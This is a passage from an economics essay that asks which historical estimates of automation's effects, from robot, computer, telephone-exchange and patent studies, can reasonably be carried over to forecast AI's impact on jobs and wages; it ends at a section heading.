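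Some models of AI leave out tasks and assume a fixed elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and their results depend heavily on its value. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages if the elasticity is below about 3 and lowers them if it is above. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) likewise treats the elasticity as the key parameter in whether displacement or productivity effects dominate. If this were right, forecasters would need to carry over only the elasticity from the past.

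In the worked example, the capital-labour elasticity is exactly 1 in all four cases, yet wages fall in one and rise in the other three. Restrepo explains that the elasticity describes how firms respond to changes in input prices. It has no bearing on what happens when machines become able to do tasks they could not do before.

The elasticity isn't a fixed feature of technology either. Acemoglu and colleagues split it into two parts:

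capital-labour elasticity = substitution between tasks + substitution within marginal tasks

When wages rise, firms economize on the tasks that people do, and they also give machines the tasks that machines could already do almost as cheaply as people. The size of this second response depends on how many tasks are near the threshold where machines and people cost the same. In one of the chapter's examples, tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity below 1, but the capital-labour elasticity for the whole economy is exactly 1. An economist who studied a setting where tasks can't move between people and machines would measure only the first response. So two well-executed studies of the same economy can produce different elasticities, and AI could raise the elasticity for office work by bringing many more tasks near the threshold.

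Oberfield and Raval (2020), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, show by a different route how the aggregate elasticity arises. They start with individual factories. When wages rise, each factory replaces some labour with capital, at a rate given by its own elasticity, σ. Factories that already use a lot of capital also gain a cost advantage and take customers from the others, at a rate given by the elasticity of demand, ε. The aggregate elasticity is a weighted average:

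aggregate elasticity = (1 − χ) × σ + χ × ε

The weight χ measures how much factories differ in their reliance on capital. It is zero if they all use the same proportion of capital and one if each uses only capital or only labour.

Oberfield and Raval estimated σ by comparing American factories in areas with different wages. Wage differences between areas last for decades, while machines cost about the same everywhere, so the comparison should capture a long-run response. High local wages might reflect unusual local technology, so Oberfield and Raval also used wage differences with other causes, such as a pleasant climate, which lets employers pay less. Their estimates of σ are mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. For the whole manufacturing sector, the elasticity is between 0.5 and 0.7.

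Under the formula, this number could change even if no factory changed its technology. In 1987 the average σ was 0.43 and the average χ within industries was about 0.1. The term in place of ε averaged 2.9 after an adjustment for purchased materials. These values give 0.68, which matches the average industry elasticity that Oberfield and Raval report. If χ doubled to 0.2, the result would be 0.92. They calculate that for χ to double, the gap between the most and least capital-intensive factories would have to more than triple. But a technology that some firms adopt fully and others hardly use would raise χ.

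The elasticity has also changed in practice. Oberfield and Raval estimate that it fell from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007. About half of the fall came from customers becoming less responsive to price, which is a change in product markets. In an earlier version of the paper, Oberfield and Raval (2014) found a stable elasticity of about 0.7, but a much higher one in less-developed countries. The change in the American figure is modest enough for a forecaster to tolerate, but the difference between countries is a stronger warning against applying the estimate in a very different setting.

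Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, estimated a higher value, about 1.25. They used data from 59 countries between 1975 and 2012, when the price of investment goods fell by about a quarter relative to consumer goods. Labour's share of income fell more in the countries where investment goods became cheaper faster. They estimate that cheaper capital explains about half of a five-percentage-point fall in the global labour share.

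Cheaper capital can explain a fall in labour's share of income only if the elasticity is above 1. If capital becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour and the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 12.5 percent more capital relative to labour, and capital's share of income rises. If the elasticity is 0.6, they use only about 6 percent more, and capital's share falls. Oberfield and Raval's estimate is below 1, which rules out cheap capital as the explanation for the falling labour share in American manufacturing. They attribute the fall to a shift in demand from labour to capital, which automation or offshoring could have caused.

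The studies differ in the variation they use as well as in the places they cover. Karabarbounis and Neiman compared long trends across countries. If machines took over more tasks in the countries where their prices fell fastest, the estimate would mix substitution with displacement. Karabarbounis and Neiman calculated that if capital also became more productive in those countries, following the pattern of overall productivity growth, this would raise their estimate by less than 0.05. That calculation might not capture a shift of tasks, because a machine can displace many people while adding little to productivity. Glover and Short (2019) applied a different method to their data and found an elasticity near or below 1. On balance, this evidence favours an elasticity below 1 for the machines of that period. The elasticity helps predict what happens when existing kinds of capital get cheaper,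 but not how many new tasks AI will take over.

### Innovation responds to wages

The threshold I depends on what inventors choose to work on. According to the theory of directed technical change, the direction of innovation responds to the prices and quantities of inputs. When labour is expensive, for example, firms have more reason to develop and adopt machines that replace it. The economist Alex Imas stresses in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that what firms automate depends on such incentives as well as on what AI can do. The number of tasks automated in a past decade therefore depends partly on wages in that decade.

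In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model, this response stabilizes the economy. Automation makes it cheaper to produce with labour, which discourages further automation and makes it more profitable to invent new tasks for people. Automation and the creation of new tasks can then continue together for a long time, with labour's share of income roughly steady. A statistician studying such an economy would find a reliable relation between the tasks lost and the tasks gained.

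But this outcome requires capital to be expensive enough relative to labour. If its long-run rental cost is low enough compared with the wage, machines end up doing every task in the model. A century of data from the balanced case would show no sign of full automation, because the correcting force would have worked throughout. The historical supply of new work is therefore a poor candidate for a structural parameter, even in the theory that gives it the most prominent role. Both those who think AI will break the pattern and those who expect it to continue need evidence about whether machines will become cheap enough relative to people.

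The size of the response matters too. In the worked example, 5 percent of tasks moved to capital. If new tasks carry the same weight as old ones and no old tasks disappear, restoring labour's 60 percent share would require new human tasks equal to one-eighth of the original number, or two and a half times as many as moved to capital.

Innovation also affects the elasticity of substitution. Oberfield and Raval's comparison of local areas can't capture inventions that are available to every factory nationwide. When they allow for such inventions, they find that an elasticity below 1 moves towards 1 in the long run without passing it. An estimate of 0.6 might then be right for the next few years but too low for the next few decades.

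Lucas's own mechanism applies here because the creation of new tasks depends on what inventors expect. Research takes years to earn a return, so inventors must forecast wages and machine prices. If they come to expect very cheap AI, they may stop developing tools that need a skilled operator, and fewer new human tasks will appear. The old relation between wages and new tasks would then no longer hold, even though the technology in use had not changed.

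### What a forecaster can carry over

The table sorts the main quantities by how far the theory supports using their past values for AI. "Conditionally stable" means that a past estimate should hold as long as the stated condition holds.

| Quantity | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Plausibly stable | It describes how far one task can make up for another in a product, whoever performs them. |
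| Productivity gain from a given cost saving | Plausibly stable | For small changes, it equals the saving multiplied by the task's share of costs. Acemoglu's projection for AI relies on this rule. |
| Fall in an adopting firm's labour share, for a given share of tasks automated | Plausibly stable in direction | Displacement lowers it whatever the capital-labour elasticity, though the size varies with the cost saving. |
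| Capital-labour elasticity within a firm | Conditionally stable | Machines must be able to do the same tasks as before, with a similar number near the threshold. |
| Capital-labour elasticity for the economy | Conditionally stable | It also requires similar differences between firms and similar competition for customers. |
| Workers' ability to move to other tasks | Conditionally stable | The tasks they used to move into must still need people. |
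| Wage effect per automated task | Not structural | Its sign depends on the cost saving and the supply of capital. |
| Pace of automation and supply of new tasks | Not structural | Both respond to wages, the price of capital and what inventors expect. |

The plausibly stable quantities all take as given which tasks machines will perform, so a forecaster can't use them without knowing those tasks. A forecaster who knows the tasks and the cost saving can work out a good deal about how automation will affect labour.

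### Tasks as a product of organization

One objection to the theory is that tasks are not natural units. A firm decides where one task stops and the next begins, and it may decide differently once it has new machines. Suppose a junior lawyer drafts contracts and a partner checks them. If an AI system can produce a draft in a minute, the office might ask for ten drafts and have one lawyer choose among them while talking to the client. It would be hard to say whether the machine had automated drafting, changed checking or helped create a new task, so the "5 percent of tasks" in the earlier example would have no clear meaning.

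Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, report that generative AI is already changing work processes, the mix of tasks and the design of organizations. Acemoglu and colleagues partly account for such changes by defining new tasks as ones that reorganize production or divide labour more finely. But they treat these as external shocks in their formulas and do not explain when a firm will reorganize. Freund and Mann (2025) go somewhat further by treating an occupation as a bundle of tasks whose relative importance shifts when AI automates some of them. This shift produces large gains for some workers and losses for others, depending on their skills. Imas adds that fitting AI into an existing organization is expensive, so firms have more reason to invest when they can automate a whole job. If so, counting automatable tasks would give the wrong answer about which jobs are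 automated first.

Defining tasks more narrowly doesn't solve the problem. Machines and people are more plausibly perfect substitutes in checking a clause for a date than in advising a client. But narrow tasks depend heavily on one another, and the basic model assumes that a machine's productivity in one task doesn't depend on who or what does the next one. Some newer models link tasks for this reason.

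The theory can answer part of the objection. Its wage formulas use the share of a group's work that moved to machines, which an economist looking back can estimate from payrolls without a permanent list of tasks. A forecaster has to start from such a list, and the available lists describe jobs as firms organized them before AI. They should work reasonably well while firms add AI to existing jobs, but less well once firms redesign jobs around it.

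## Estimates from robots, computers and telephone exchanges

Task-based theory suggests that the displacement a machine causes should carry over to new settings better than its net effect on jobs and wages. Economists have measured the effects of some machines in several countries and periods, which allows a rough check. Robots offer the best comparison, since a welding robot does much the same work in Michigan as in Bavaria.

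### Robots in the United States

These studies define an industrial robot as a reprogrammable machine that can weld, paint, assemble or pack without a human operator. American firms added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated how these robots affected employment and wages by comparing 722 commuting zones, areas where most residents also work.

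The available data count robots by industry and not by place. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each area's exposure from the industries it had before robots spread:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of an area's workers make cars and that carmakers add 40 robots per thousand workers. The area's exposure from carmaking is then four robots per thousand workers. An American industry might buy robots because of its own problems, such as worsening labour relations, which could also reduce employment directly. To avoid attributing those job losses to robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the growth of robots in the same industries in Europe, where adoption was further ahead.

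Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent, relative to areas without robots. The fall in employment amounts to about six jobs per robot. Most of the lost jobs were outside manufacturing, in businesses that depended on local spending, such as shops and construction firms. The most exposed areas had followed the same trends as other areas between 1970 and 1990, so a decline that began before the robots arrived probably doesn't explain the losses.

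Areas whose industries invested heavily in information technology, or in capital generally, had no fall in employment or wages comparable to that in areas with heavy robot adoption. A forecaster who applies the robot coefficient to AI therefore assumes that AI will affect employment and wages more as robots did than as earlier software did.

### From local effects to national ones

Forecasters often use a smaller pair of numbers from the same study. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that, nationally, each additional robot per thousand workers cuts wages by 0.42 percent and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot. They could not get these figures from the regression alone because of the missing intercept.

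A hypothetical country has two regions of equal size. Firms in the north install two robots per thousand workers and firms in the south install none, so the national average is one. Employment in the north falls by 0.78 percentage points relative to the south, so a regression gives a fall of 0.39 points for each robot per thousand workers. But the robots also make goods cheaper in both regions, so households have more to spend, and northerners who lose their jobs buy less from the south. The table shows three possible sizes for this shared effect, in percentage points of employment.

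| Shared effect | Change in the north | Change in the south | Regression estimate | National change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.19 | −0.59 | +0.19 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| +0.60 | −0.18 | +0.60 | −0.39 | +0.21 |
| −0.20 | −0.98 | −0.20 | −0.39 | −0.59 |

National employment rises in one of the three cases and falls in the other two, but an economist with data on both regions would report the same coefficient in all three, and more data of the same kind would not tell the cases apart.

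The first row matches the national employment figure that Acemoglu and Restrepo reached with a model of trade between areas. They assumed, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people and costs about 30 percent less than the labour it replaces. They then set the two remaining parameters, how readily people stop working when wages fall and how hard it is to install more robots, so that the model reproduced their local estimates. Plausible changes to the assumed values made little difference to the national result.

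That check is useful for judging what robots did before 2007, but less useful for AI, because Acemoglu and Restrepo matched the model to the same local estimates each time. If AI were 80 percent cheaper than the labour it replaced, the local estimates would probably change too, and the shared effect could be much larger. The national coefficient therefore depends on the cost of robots in a particular period, even though it looks like a general fact about automation.

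### The same machine in other periods and countries

The local estimates also vary with the years studied. Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated their analysis for several periods, each time calculating the effect of one more robot per thousand workers:

| Period | Employment-to-population ratio | Hourly wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.39 points | −0.77% |
| 1990–2014 | −0.25 points | −1.13% |
| 2000–2007 | −0.59 points | −1.19% |
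| 2000–2014 | −0.34 points | −1.60% |

Every estimate is negative, so the direction seems reliable for American areas, but the sizes are much less stable. The wage effect for 2000–2014 is twice the one for 1990–2007, and their margins of error do not overlap. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages kept falling in the affected areas and that some of the lost jobs then came back, which would explain why the longer periods show smaller employment losses. If so, a five-year forecast would need a different coefficient from a twenty-year forecast. The national estimates have also changed since an earlier version of the paper, in which Acemoglu and Restrepo gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent for wages.

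Germany is a harder test, because it uses far more robots than the United States and has different labour institutions. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied nearly the same method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014 and found no effect on total employment. Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and about two more jobs in other sectors, mostly in firms that sell services to other businesses.

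Dauth and colleagues report two margins of error. Under the wider one, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain in services is clearly different from zero once they control for trade and computer investment. The evidence against a large overall loss is stronger. Their central estimate is a gain of 0.3 jobs per robot, and even the wider margin, roughly four jobs either way, excludes a loss of six.

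Manufacturing accounts for a little over a third of the American loss, or between two and three jobs per robot. So direct displacement differs less between the countries than the net effect does. The countries differ more in the rest of the local economy, which shrank in the exposed American areas and grew in the German ones. This is roughly what the theory predicts, although a comparison of two countries can't establish it.

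Dauth and colleagues give several reasons why Germany might differ. Displacement was concentrated in regions with weaker unions. Existing factory workers were more likely to stay with their employer when robots arrived, often in a new and better-paid occupation, perhaps because German firms find it expensive to dismiss people. Robots mainly hurt young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing and started in services instead. More young people in the exposed regions also chose university over vocational training. An estimate of the effect of robots in Germany therefore includes people's responses to robots, and those responses could change if people expected a different technology.

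The growth in services came mainly from regions exposed to robots in carmaking. Germany exports many cars, so cheaper production may have won customers abroad. Countries can't all gain customers from one another when they adopt the same technology, so this part of the German result is a poor guide to the effects of a technology that spreads everywhere at once. German regions also added an average of 4.6 robots per thousand workers, far more than American regions did. If each extra robot has a smaller effect once a factory has many, robots could affect both economies in the same way and still produce different results. The data can't distinguish this from a real difference between the two economies.

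In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity and lowered the prices of the industries' products. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, but the share of low-skilled workers fell. In an earlier version, they also found some evidence that middle-skilled workers lost hours. Comparisons between industries also have a missing intercept, because they leave out jobs that appear or disappear in the shops and service firms around a factory.

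Together, the robot studies support the fairly narrow forecast that a machine that takes over factory tasks reduces employment in the jobs made up of those tasks. Whether the surrounding economy gained or lost jobs differed between Germany and the United States, two rich countries with the same technology. AI differs from robots in more ways than those countries differ from each other, so I see no good reason to apply the robot studies' estimates of the net effect on employment to AI.

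### Computers and the demand for graduates

The literature on computers includes a rare case in which economists fitted a model to one period and later compared its forecast with what happened. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy published the model in 1992, using American data from 1963 to 1987. It explains the college premium, the gap between the wages of college and high school graduates, by a race between the demand for graduates and their supply:

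log(college wage / high school wage) = a + g × year − (1/σ) × log(college labour / high school labour)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups of workers, which Katz and Murphy estimated at about 1.4. The trend, g, is the rate at which demand shifts towards graduates, after taking account of supply. They estimated that it raised the premium by about 3.3 percent a year. If the relative supply of graduates grows by 5 percent a year, the model predicts that the premium falls by about 0.3 percent a year. If supply growth slows to 2.5 percent, the premium rises by about 1.5 percent a year. The model could therefore explain why the premium fell in the 1970s, when the supply of graduates grew quickly, and rose in the 1980s, when it grew more slowly.

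The forecast remained accurate for about five years after the original sample ended. From 1992 the premium grew more slowly than the model predicted, and Bengali, Valletta and Zhao note that the model has overpredicted it ever since. Autor, Katz and Kearney repaired the fit by letting the trend, g, slow down in 1992. But g covers every source of rising demand that the model omits, so changing it doesn't explain why the forecast failed. The slowdown is also puzzling because computers were still spreading quickly through offices at the time.

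The estimate of the elasticity, σ, was also less secure than it looked. It rises considerably if the model is fitted to the longer period with a constant trend, but stays close to the original value if the trend is allowed to slow after 1992. So a parameter that is supposed to describe technology depends on a judgement about the trend that the data alone can't settle. Lucas expected models to forecast well in the short term and fail later, as this one did, but nothing shows that changed expectations caused the failure here. A change in how computers affected the demand for skills is at least as plausible an explanation.

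In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called a task routine if programmers could write explicit rules for it, as they can for bookkeeping. They found that industries that were quicker to adopt computers moved labour from routine tasks to analytical and interpersonal ones. They estimated that these shifts explain about 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Autor and David Dorn (2013) applied the idea to local areas and found that those that had specialized in routine work adopted more computers after 1980, while their less educated workers moved into low-paid services such as cleaning and food preparation. Employment grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrank in the middle, a pattern known as polarization.

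These findings rest on the premise that computers could not do non-routine cognitive work. Autor, Levy and Murnane listed legal writing and medical diagnosis among the tasks that computers would help people to do. That was reasonable when software followed rules written in advance. But machine learning systems infer rules from examples, as Deming, Ong and Summers point out in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), so nobody needs to state the rules. Someone who applied the old coefficients to AI would count lawyers among the likely winners because their work is not routine. The general idea that machines displace people from tasks that machines can do more cheaply could still hold, but applying it to AI requires a new list of those tasks.

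Polarization ended before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Deming and colleagues calculate that between 2016 and 2022 the low-paid and middle-paid occupations' shares of employment each fell by about 2 percentage points, while the high-paid share rose by slightly more than 4. Low-paid service jobs had stopped growing in the early 2010s, and Deming and colleagues think rising wages at the bottom were a more direct cause than technology. A forecaster in 2010 who expected displaced clerks to keep moving into service work would soon have been wrong, even without any advance in AI.

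### Telephone operators

Robots and computers spread gradually and affected many jobs at once. The mechanization of American telephone exchanges is easier to study because it removed one occupation, city by city. In 1920 telephone operator was among the most common jobs for American women. AT&T then installed equipment that let callers dial numbers themselves, and by 1940 over half of the network used it.

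In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared 261 smaller cities that switched to dialling by 1940 with about 2,600 that did not. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, which the study takes into account, but some of the timing was close to accidental. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

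After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. This eliminated nearly 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group that AT&T mostly hired. Feigenbaum and Gross combined census records with family trees posted online to follow operators through marriages and changes of name. Operators whose city switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later than those in other cities. Among women over 25, the switch reduced the chance of having any job by about 7 points. Operators who kept working were about 10 points more likely to end up in a lower-paying occupation.

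A government survey at the time found that, of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later and 33 had found work in other industries. Many of these women had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

Younger women who entered the labour market after the switch fared much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became secretaries and typists, and others found lower-paid work in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence of a significant fall in local wages either, though the wage data are limited. The dial system raised productivity very little, so cheaper telephone service can't explain the new jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire, since most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed such workers before.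 They reach this explanation partly by ruling out others, so it is less certain than the finding on employment.

Feigenbaum and Gross's study of telephone exchanges is probably the best evidence that a local economy can replace an occupation that disappears suddenly. They think the lessons are general, but they found that the recovery depended on local conditions. Displacement seems to have outweighed the new jobs in cities with a lot of manufacturing, which offered young women fewer alternatives, and in cities where the Great Depression had weakened demand. Elsewhere, other employers had to absorb only about 2 percent of young women's jobs. The same process would probably not work as well if employers cut many entry-level office jobs at once.

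The work that absorbed these women has since declined too. Deming and colleagues report that secretaries, typists and similar office staff fell from 5.8 percent of American jobs in 1990 to 2.2 percent in 2024. AI now does much of the writing and scheduling that remains. The telephone study supports a forecast that later cohorts will find other work, but only if they have a comparable occupation to enter.

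The sudden job losses in each city also followed a long delay. AT&T took nearly a century to automate its switching, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Operators were involved in almost everything else the company did, so it had to adapt both the business and the machines before it could replace the operators. Even then, the machines were profitable only in larger markets. A forecaster would expect change too soon if they used only the local results, but with only the national record they would underestimate how abruptly a particular group of workers can lose their jobs.

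### An unusually calm period

Deming and colleagues compared the robot and computer era with earlier ones using a measure they call churn. They divided American jobs into 20 broad groups and added up the changes in each group's share of employment over a decade, counting both gains and losses as positive. For example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points to churn, and business occupations grew from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which adds 1.4.

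By this measure, the years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest since the series began in 1880. The most disrupted period was 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, office and professional work grew, and cars replaced railways. The main robot studies use data from 1990 to 2014, so their coefficients come from a labour market that was changing slowly by historical standards, and robots were only a small part of that change. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that imports from China reduced employment in the affected American areas about two and a half times as much as robots did.

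Churn is an imperfect measure of technological change. It also reflects trade, migration and changing tastes, and it misses changes within occupations, which made up almost half of the effect that Autor, Levy and Murnane measured for computers. Churn rose sharply after the pandemic. It was higher between 2010 and 2022 than in any period since the 1970s, although this period is 12 years rather than ten, and Deming and colleagues do not know whether the increase will last.

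A coefficient estimated from small changes may not apply to large ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo considered a scenario in which American firms added 5.25 robots per thousand workers between 2015 and 2025. They multiplied that increase by their national estimates and got a fall of about 1 percentage point in the employment-to-population ratio and 2 points less wage growth. They warned that the response might differ once robots became widespread and that some economy-wide effects might take a long time to appear. The same multiplication is riskier for AI, which could affect many more occupations than robots have.

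Some older episodes brought much larger changes, but slowly. Farming employed more than 40 percent of American workers in 1880 and about 3 percent in 1970, a loss of roughly 4 percentage points per decade. Many farm workers could finish their careers while their children took other jobs. The automation of telephone exchanges eliminated an occupation from a city almost at once, but it affected few workers. If AI displaces a large share of workers within a few years, neither case will be a close precedent.

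## Two centuries of patents: which relations held and which reversed

The studies of robots, computers and telephone exchanges each follow one technology, so they can't show whether exposure has the same effect when a different kind of technology arrives. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) used American patents to measure exposure to many technologies, and compared it with the growth of occupations between 1850 and 2020. They found that occupations whose manual tasks were exposed to new technology grew more slowly than others throughout the past century. The relation between growth and the exposure of cognitive tasks changed from positive to negative.

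### Matching patents to tasks

The team used a language model to summarize about 12 million patents. Another model, which could search the web, listed about 14 tasks for each census occupation in each decade. The team then converted each summary and each task into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A task counts as exposed to a patent if the two are among the most similar 5 percent of pairs. A task's exposure in a decade is the share of that decade's patents to which it is exposed.

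Many of the links make sense. Patents for automatic telephone exchanges match telephone operators, and a refrigerator patent matches ice dealers. Other links look wrong, such as the one between the spindle of a mechanical cotton picker and textile weavers, since the machine did the work of field hands. A match also doesn't imply replacement. A patent for a calculating machine matches the accountant's task of preparing financial statements, but such a machine could have made accountants more useful.

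The early task lists are hard to check, because the government's first dictionary of occupations dates from 1939. In a comment published with the study, the economist William Kerr worried that the language model might project today's knowledge onto the past. At the conference where the team presented the work, another economist, Katharine Abraham, suggested telling the model to ignore the official descriptions of later decades and seeing whether its lists still matched them. Papanikolaou replied that the model doesn't always follow such instructions, and that nobody can be certain which sources it draws on. The choice of model matters most for the nineteenth century. For 1850 to 1920, the main estimate over ten years is −8.8 with one model's task lists and +1.5 with another's. After 1910, the models give comparable results.

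Inventors might also aim at occupations where workers are becoming scarce, so employment and patents could move together without one causing the other. To deal with this, Schmidt and colleagues predicted the patents in each field from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. For example, breakthroughs in information storage led to more patents in computing during the 1980s and 1990s, and a shortage of bookkeepers probably didn't cause those breakthroughs. Estimates that use only these predicted patents are close to the ordinary estimates.

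### Mean exposure and concentration

The team's model reduces a technology's direct effect on an occupation to two statistics. Mean exposure is the average across the occupation's tasks. Concentration is the variance across them, which is high when the technology affects a few tasks strongly and leaves the rest alone. Employment then follows approximately this rule:

change in log employment ≈ −a × mean exposure + b × concentration + industry growth + economy-wide growth

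In the model, the coefficient a is positive if employers substitute machines for people within a task more readily than they substitute one occupation for another, because displacement then outweighs the extra demand for the occupation's cheaper work. The coefficient b is positive because workers can move their time to tasks that the machine doesn't do. In an invented example, machines get 10 percent cheaper in all ten of one occupation's tasks and 50 percent cheaper in two of another's ten. Mean exposure is 10 percent in both, but people in the second occupation can spend more time on the other eight tasks.

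Occupations with mean exposure one standard deviation higher grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade. One standard deviation more concentration, at the same mean, offset 6 to 7 points of that. These effects are substantial, but exposure explains only a small part of the variation in occupations' growth, which has a standard deviation of about 75 points a decade. The effects also build slowly, with the coefficients growing for about fifty years after a given decade's patents.

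All these figures compare occupations with each other in the same decade, so they have a missing intercept, as the robot studies do.

### Manual and cognitive tasks

A forecaster needs to know whether the coefficients stayed the same as the technology changed. The team split mean exposure into manual, cognitive and interpersonal parts and estimated how each part was related to employment growth in two periods. The table gives the ten-year results without a term for concentration, with standard errors in brackets.

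| Exposed tasks | 1910–1970 | 1960–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | −1.77 (0.40) | −2.57 (0.33) |
| Cognitive | +5.29 (1.50) | −1.31 (0.63) |
| Interpersonal | −1.07 (2.75) | +0.69 (4.17) |

If the two periods are treated as independent samples, the difference between the manual coefficients is about 1.5 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. The difference between the cognitive coefficients is about four times its standard error. Adding concentration to the regression changes the sizes of the coefficients, but the cognitive coefficient is still positive in the first period and negative in the second. The interpersonal estimates are too imprecise to support a conclusion in either period.

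In the sixty years before 1970, occupations grew faster when new technology affected their cognitive tasks. An economist who used that estimate in 1970 to predict the effect of computers would have got the sign wrong. Pooling the whole century would not have helped, because the coefficient for 1910–2020 is 0.74 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It averages a period when machines mostly helped people think with one when software took over some of the thinking. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that software probably took over only routine cognitive tasks.

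The change in technology is enough to explain the reversal. Computers could do things that adding machines could not, so the old estimate would have failed even if firms and workers had formed no expectations about the future. The manual coefficient held despite this change, perhaps because a machine that lifts or welds replaces the same human effort whether or not a computer controls it.

### Displacement and its offsets

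The forces that offset displacement were less stable than displacement itself. In regressions that compare occupations within broad sectors, occupations with mean exposure one standard deviation higher had 10.0 points less growth over a decade in 1910–1970 and 7.2 points less in 1960–2020, a difference within the margins of error. But the gain from concentration fell from 10.0 points to 1.5, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the gain from working in an industry with fast-growing patenting fell from 16.8 points to 5.4.

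The paper calls the two periods broadly comparable, which is fair for displacement. But the offsets were weaker in the second period, so a forecaster who assumed they would stay the same would have been much too optimistic.

The industry figure is also hard to interpret. Christina Patterson, who wrote the other published comment, pointed out that the telephone industry patented long-distance repeaters and better cables as well as automatic exchanges. The repeaters and cables expanded the market for telephone service without automating anyone's work. A positive coefficient therefore shows that inventive industries hire more people, but not that automation creates enough extra demand to make up for the jobs it removes.

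Between 1880 and 1920, neither mean exposure nor concentration was clearly related to employment. Schmidt and colleagues give several possible reasons. Machines of that era may have complemented labour more, especially skilled office workers. Railways opened new markets for factory goods, and immigration supplied many workers suited to factory jobs. The census also often gave factory hands a different occupation code from the artisans they replaced. There may have been no relation, or the data may be too poor to show one. The team excluded these decades from most of the later analysis, so the stability they report applies to the period since 1910.

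They also calculated how much technology contributed to the growth of educated work. From 1910 to 2020, employment grew 3.1 percentage points a year faster in the most educated fifth of occupations than in the least educated fifth, and technology accounts for 1.1 of those points. From 1980 to 2020, the gap was 2.0 points a year, of which technology accounts for 0.9. But they multiplied each decade's exposure by coefficients estimated from that same decade. This is a reasonable way to describe what happened but a poor test of forecasting, because the coefficients could have changed every decade without worsening the fit.

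### Older workers and younger ones

The team also used the census to follow age groups. Each additional standard deviation of mean exposure lowered an occupation's employment over ten years by 2.4 percent among people who began the decade aged 16 to 25, which is within the margin of error. The loss was 6.7 percent for those aged 26 to 45 and 11.4 percent for those aged 46 to 65. The team attributes this pattern to new technology making existing skills obsolete, because older workers have more of those skills.

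The pattern weakens when the regression includes concentration. The losses are then 14.6, 12.4 and 17.3 percent, and the difference between the youngest and oldest groups could be due to chance. Young workers were just as exposed to displacement, but they gained about twice as much as the oldest when a technology affected only some of their tasks, presumably because they found it easier to take up the others. Over twenty years, the oldest group still lost far more than the youngest (52.5 percent against 26.6). By then its members were aged 66 to 85, and the sample stops at 75, so this comparison must partly reflect how early people retired.

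*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and no fall among experienced workers in them. It would therefore be risky to assume that AI will hit older workers hardest, as past technologies did. That historical pattern depends on young people being able to move to tasks that machines don't do. If AI does the simpler tasks that beginners learn on, young people may have fewer tasks to move to.

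### Patterson's core task

Patterson's main objection is that the data's measure of concentration counts every task on the language model's list equally, whereas the theoretical model weights tasks by their importance. She asked a language model for the tasks of a 1920s telephone operator and got twelve, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. Most of these are parts of one core task, connecting and managing calls. The automatic exchange eliminated that core task, but in the data it would appear to affect many tasks, with low concentration.

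The coefficient on concentration might therefore be positive because occupations with concentrated exposure did better when the technology reached only their peripheral tasks, even if nobody moved any time from one task to another. The model's explanation is more hopeful for workers exposed to AI, because it implies that lawyers could lose drafting and do well by spending more time with clients. On Patterson's reading, they would do well only if drafting had never been the core of the job.

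Lawrence Schmidt replied that a long list may weight tasks implicitly, since an important task breaks into more fragments. This works if more important tasks do produce more fragments, but Patterson noted that tollbooth operators and dentists get lists of similar length, which suggests that the language model mostly generates a set number of tasks whatever the occupation. Papanikolaou gave a better reply, that the team had used official importance weights in related work and found similar results, although those weights cover only recent decades. One of the paper's own checks is less reassuring, because the coefficient on concentration fell sharply and became imprecise when the team controlled for how much of each occupation was manual or cognitive at the start.

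Patterson suggested asking a language model for the weights too, and her trial with one gave connecting and monitoring calls a weight of about 80 percent in the operator's job. Schmidt and Papanikolaou doubted that current models could produce such numbers reliably. The historical weights therefore remain unmeasured, and the data can't fully distinguish between the two explanations.

### From the patent record to a forecast

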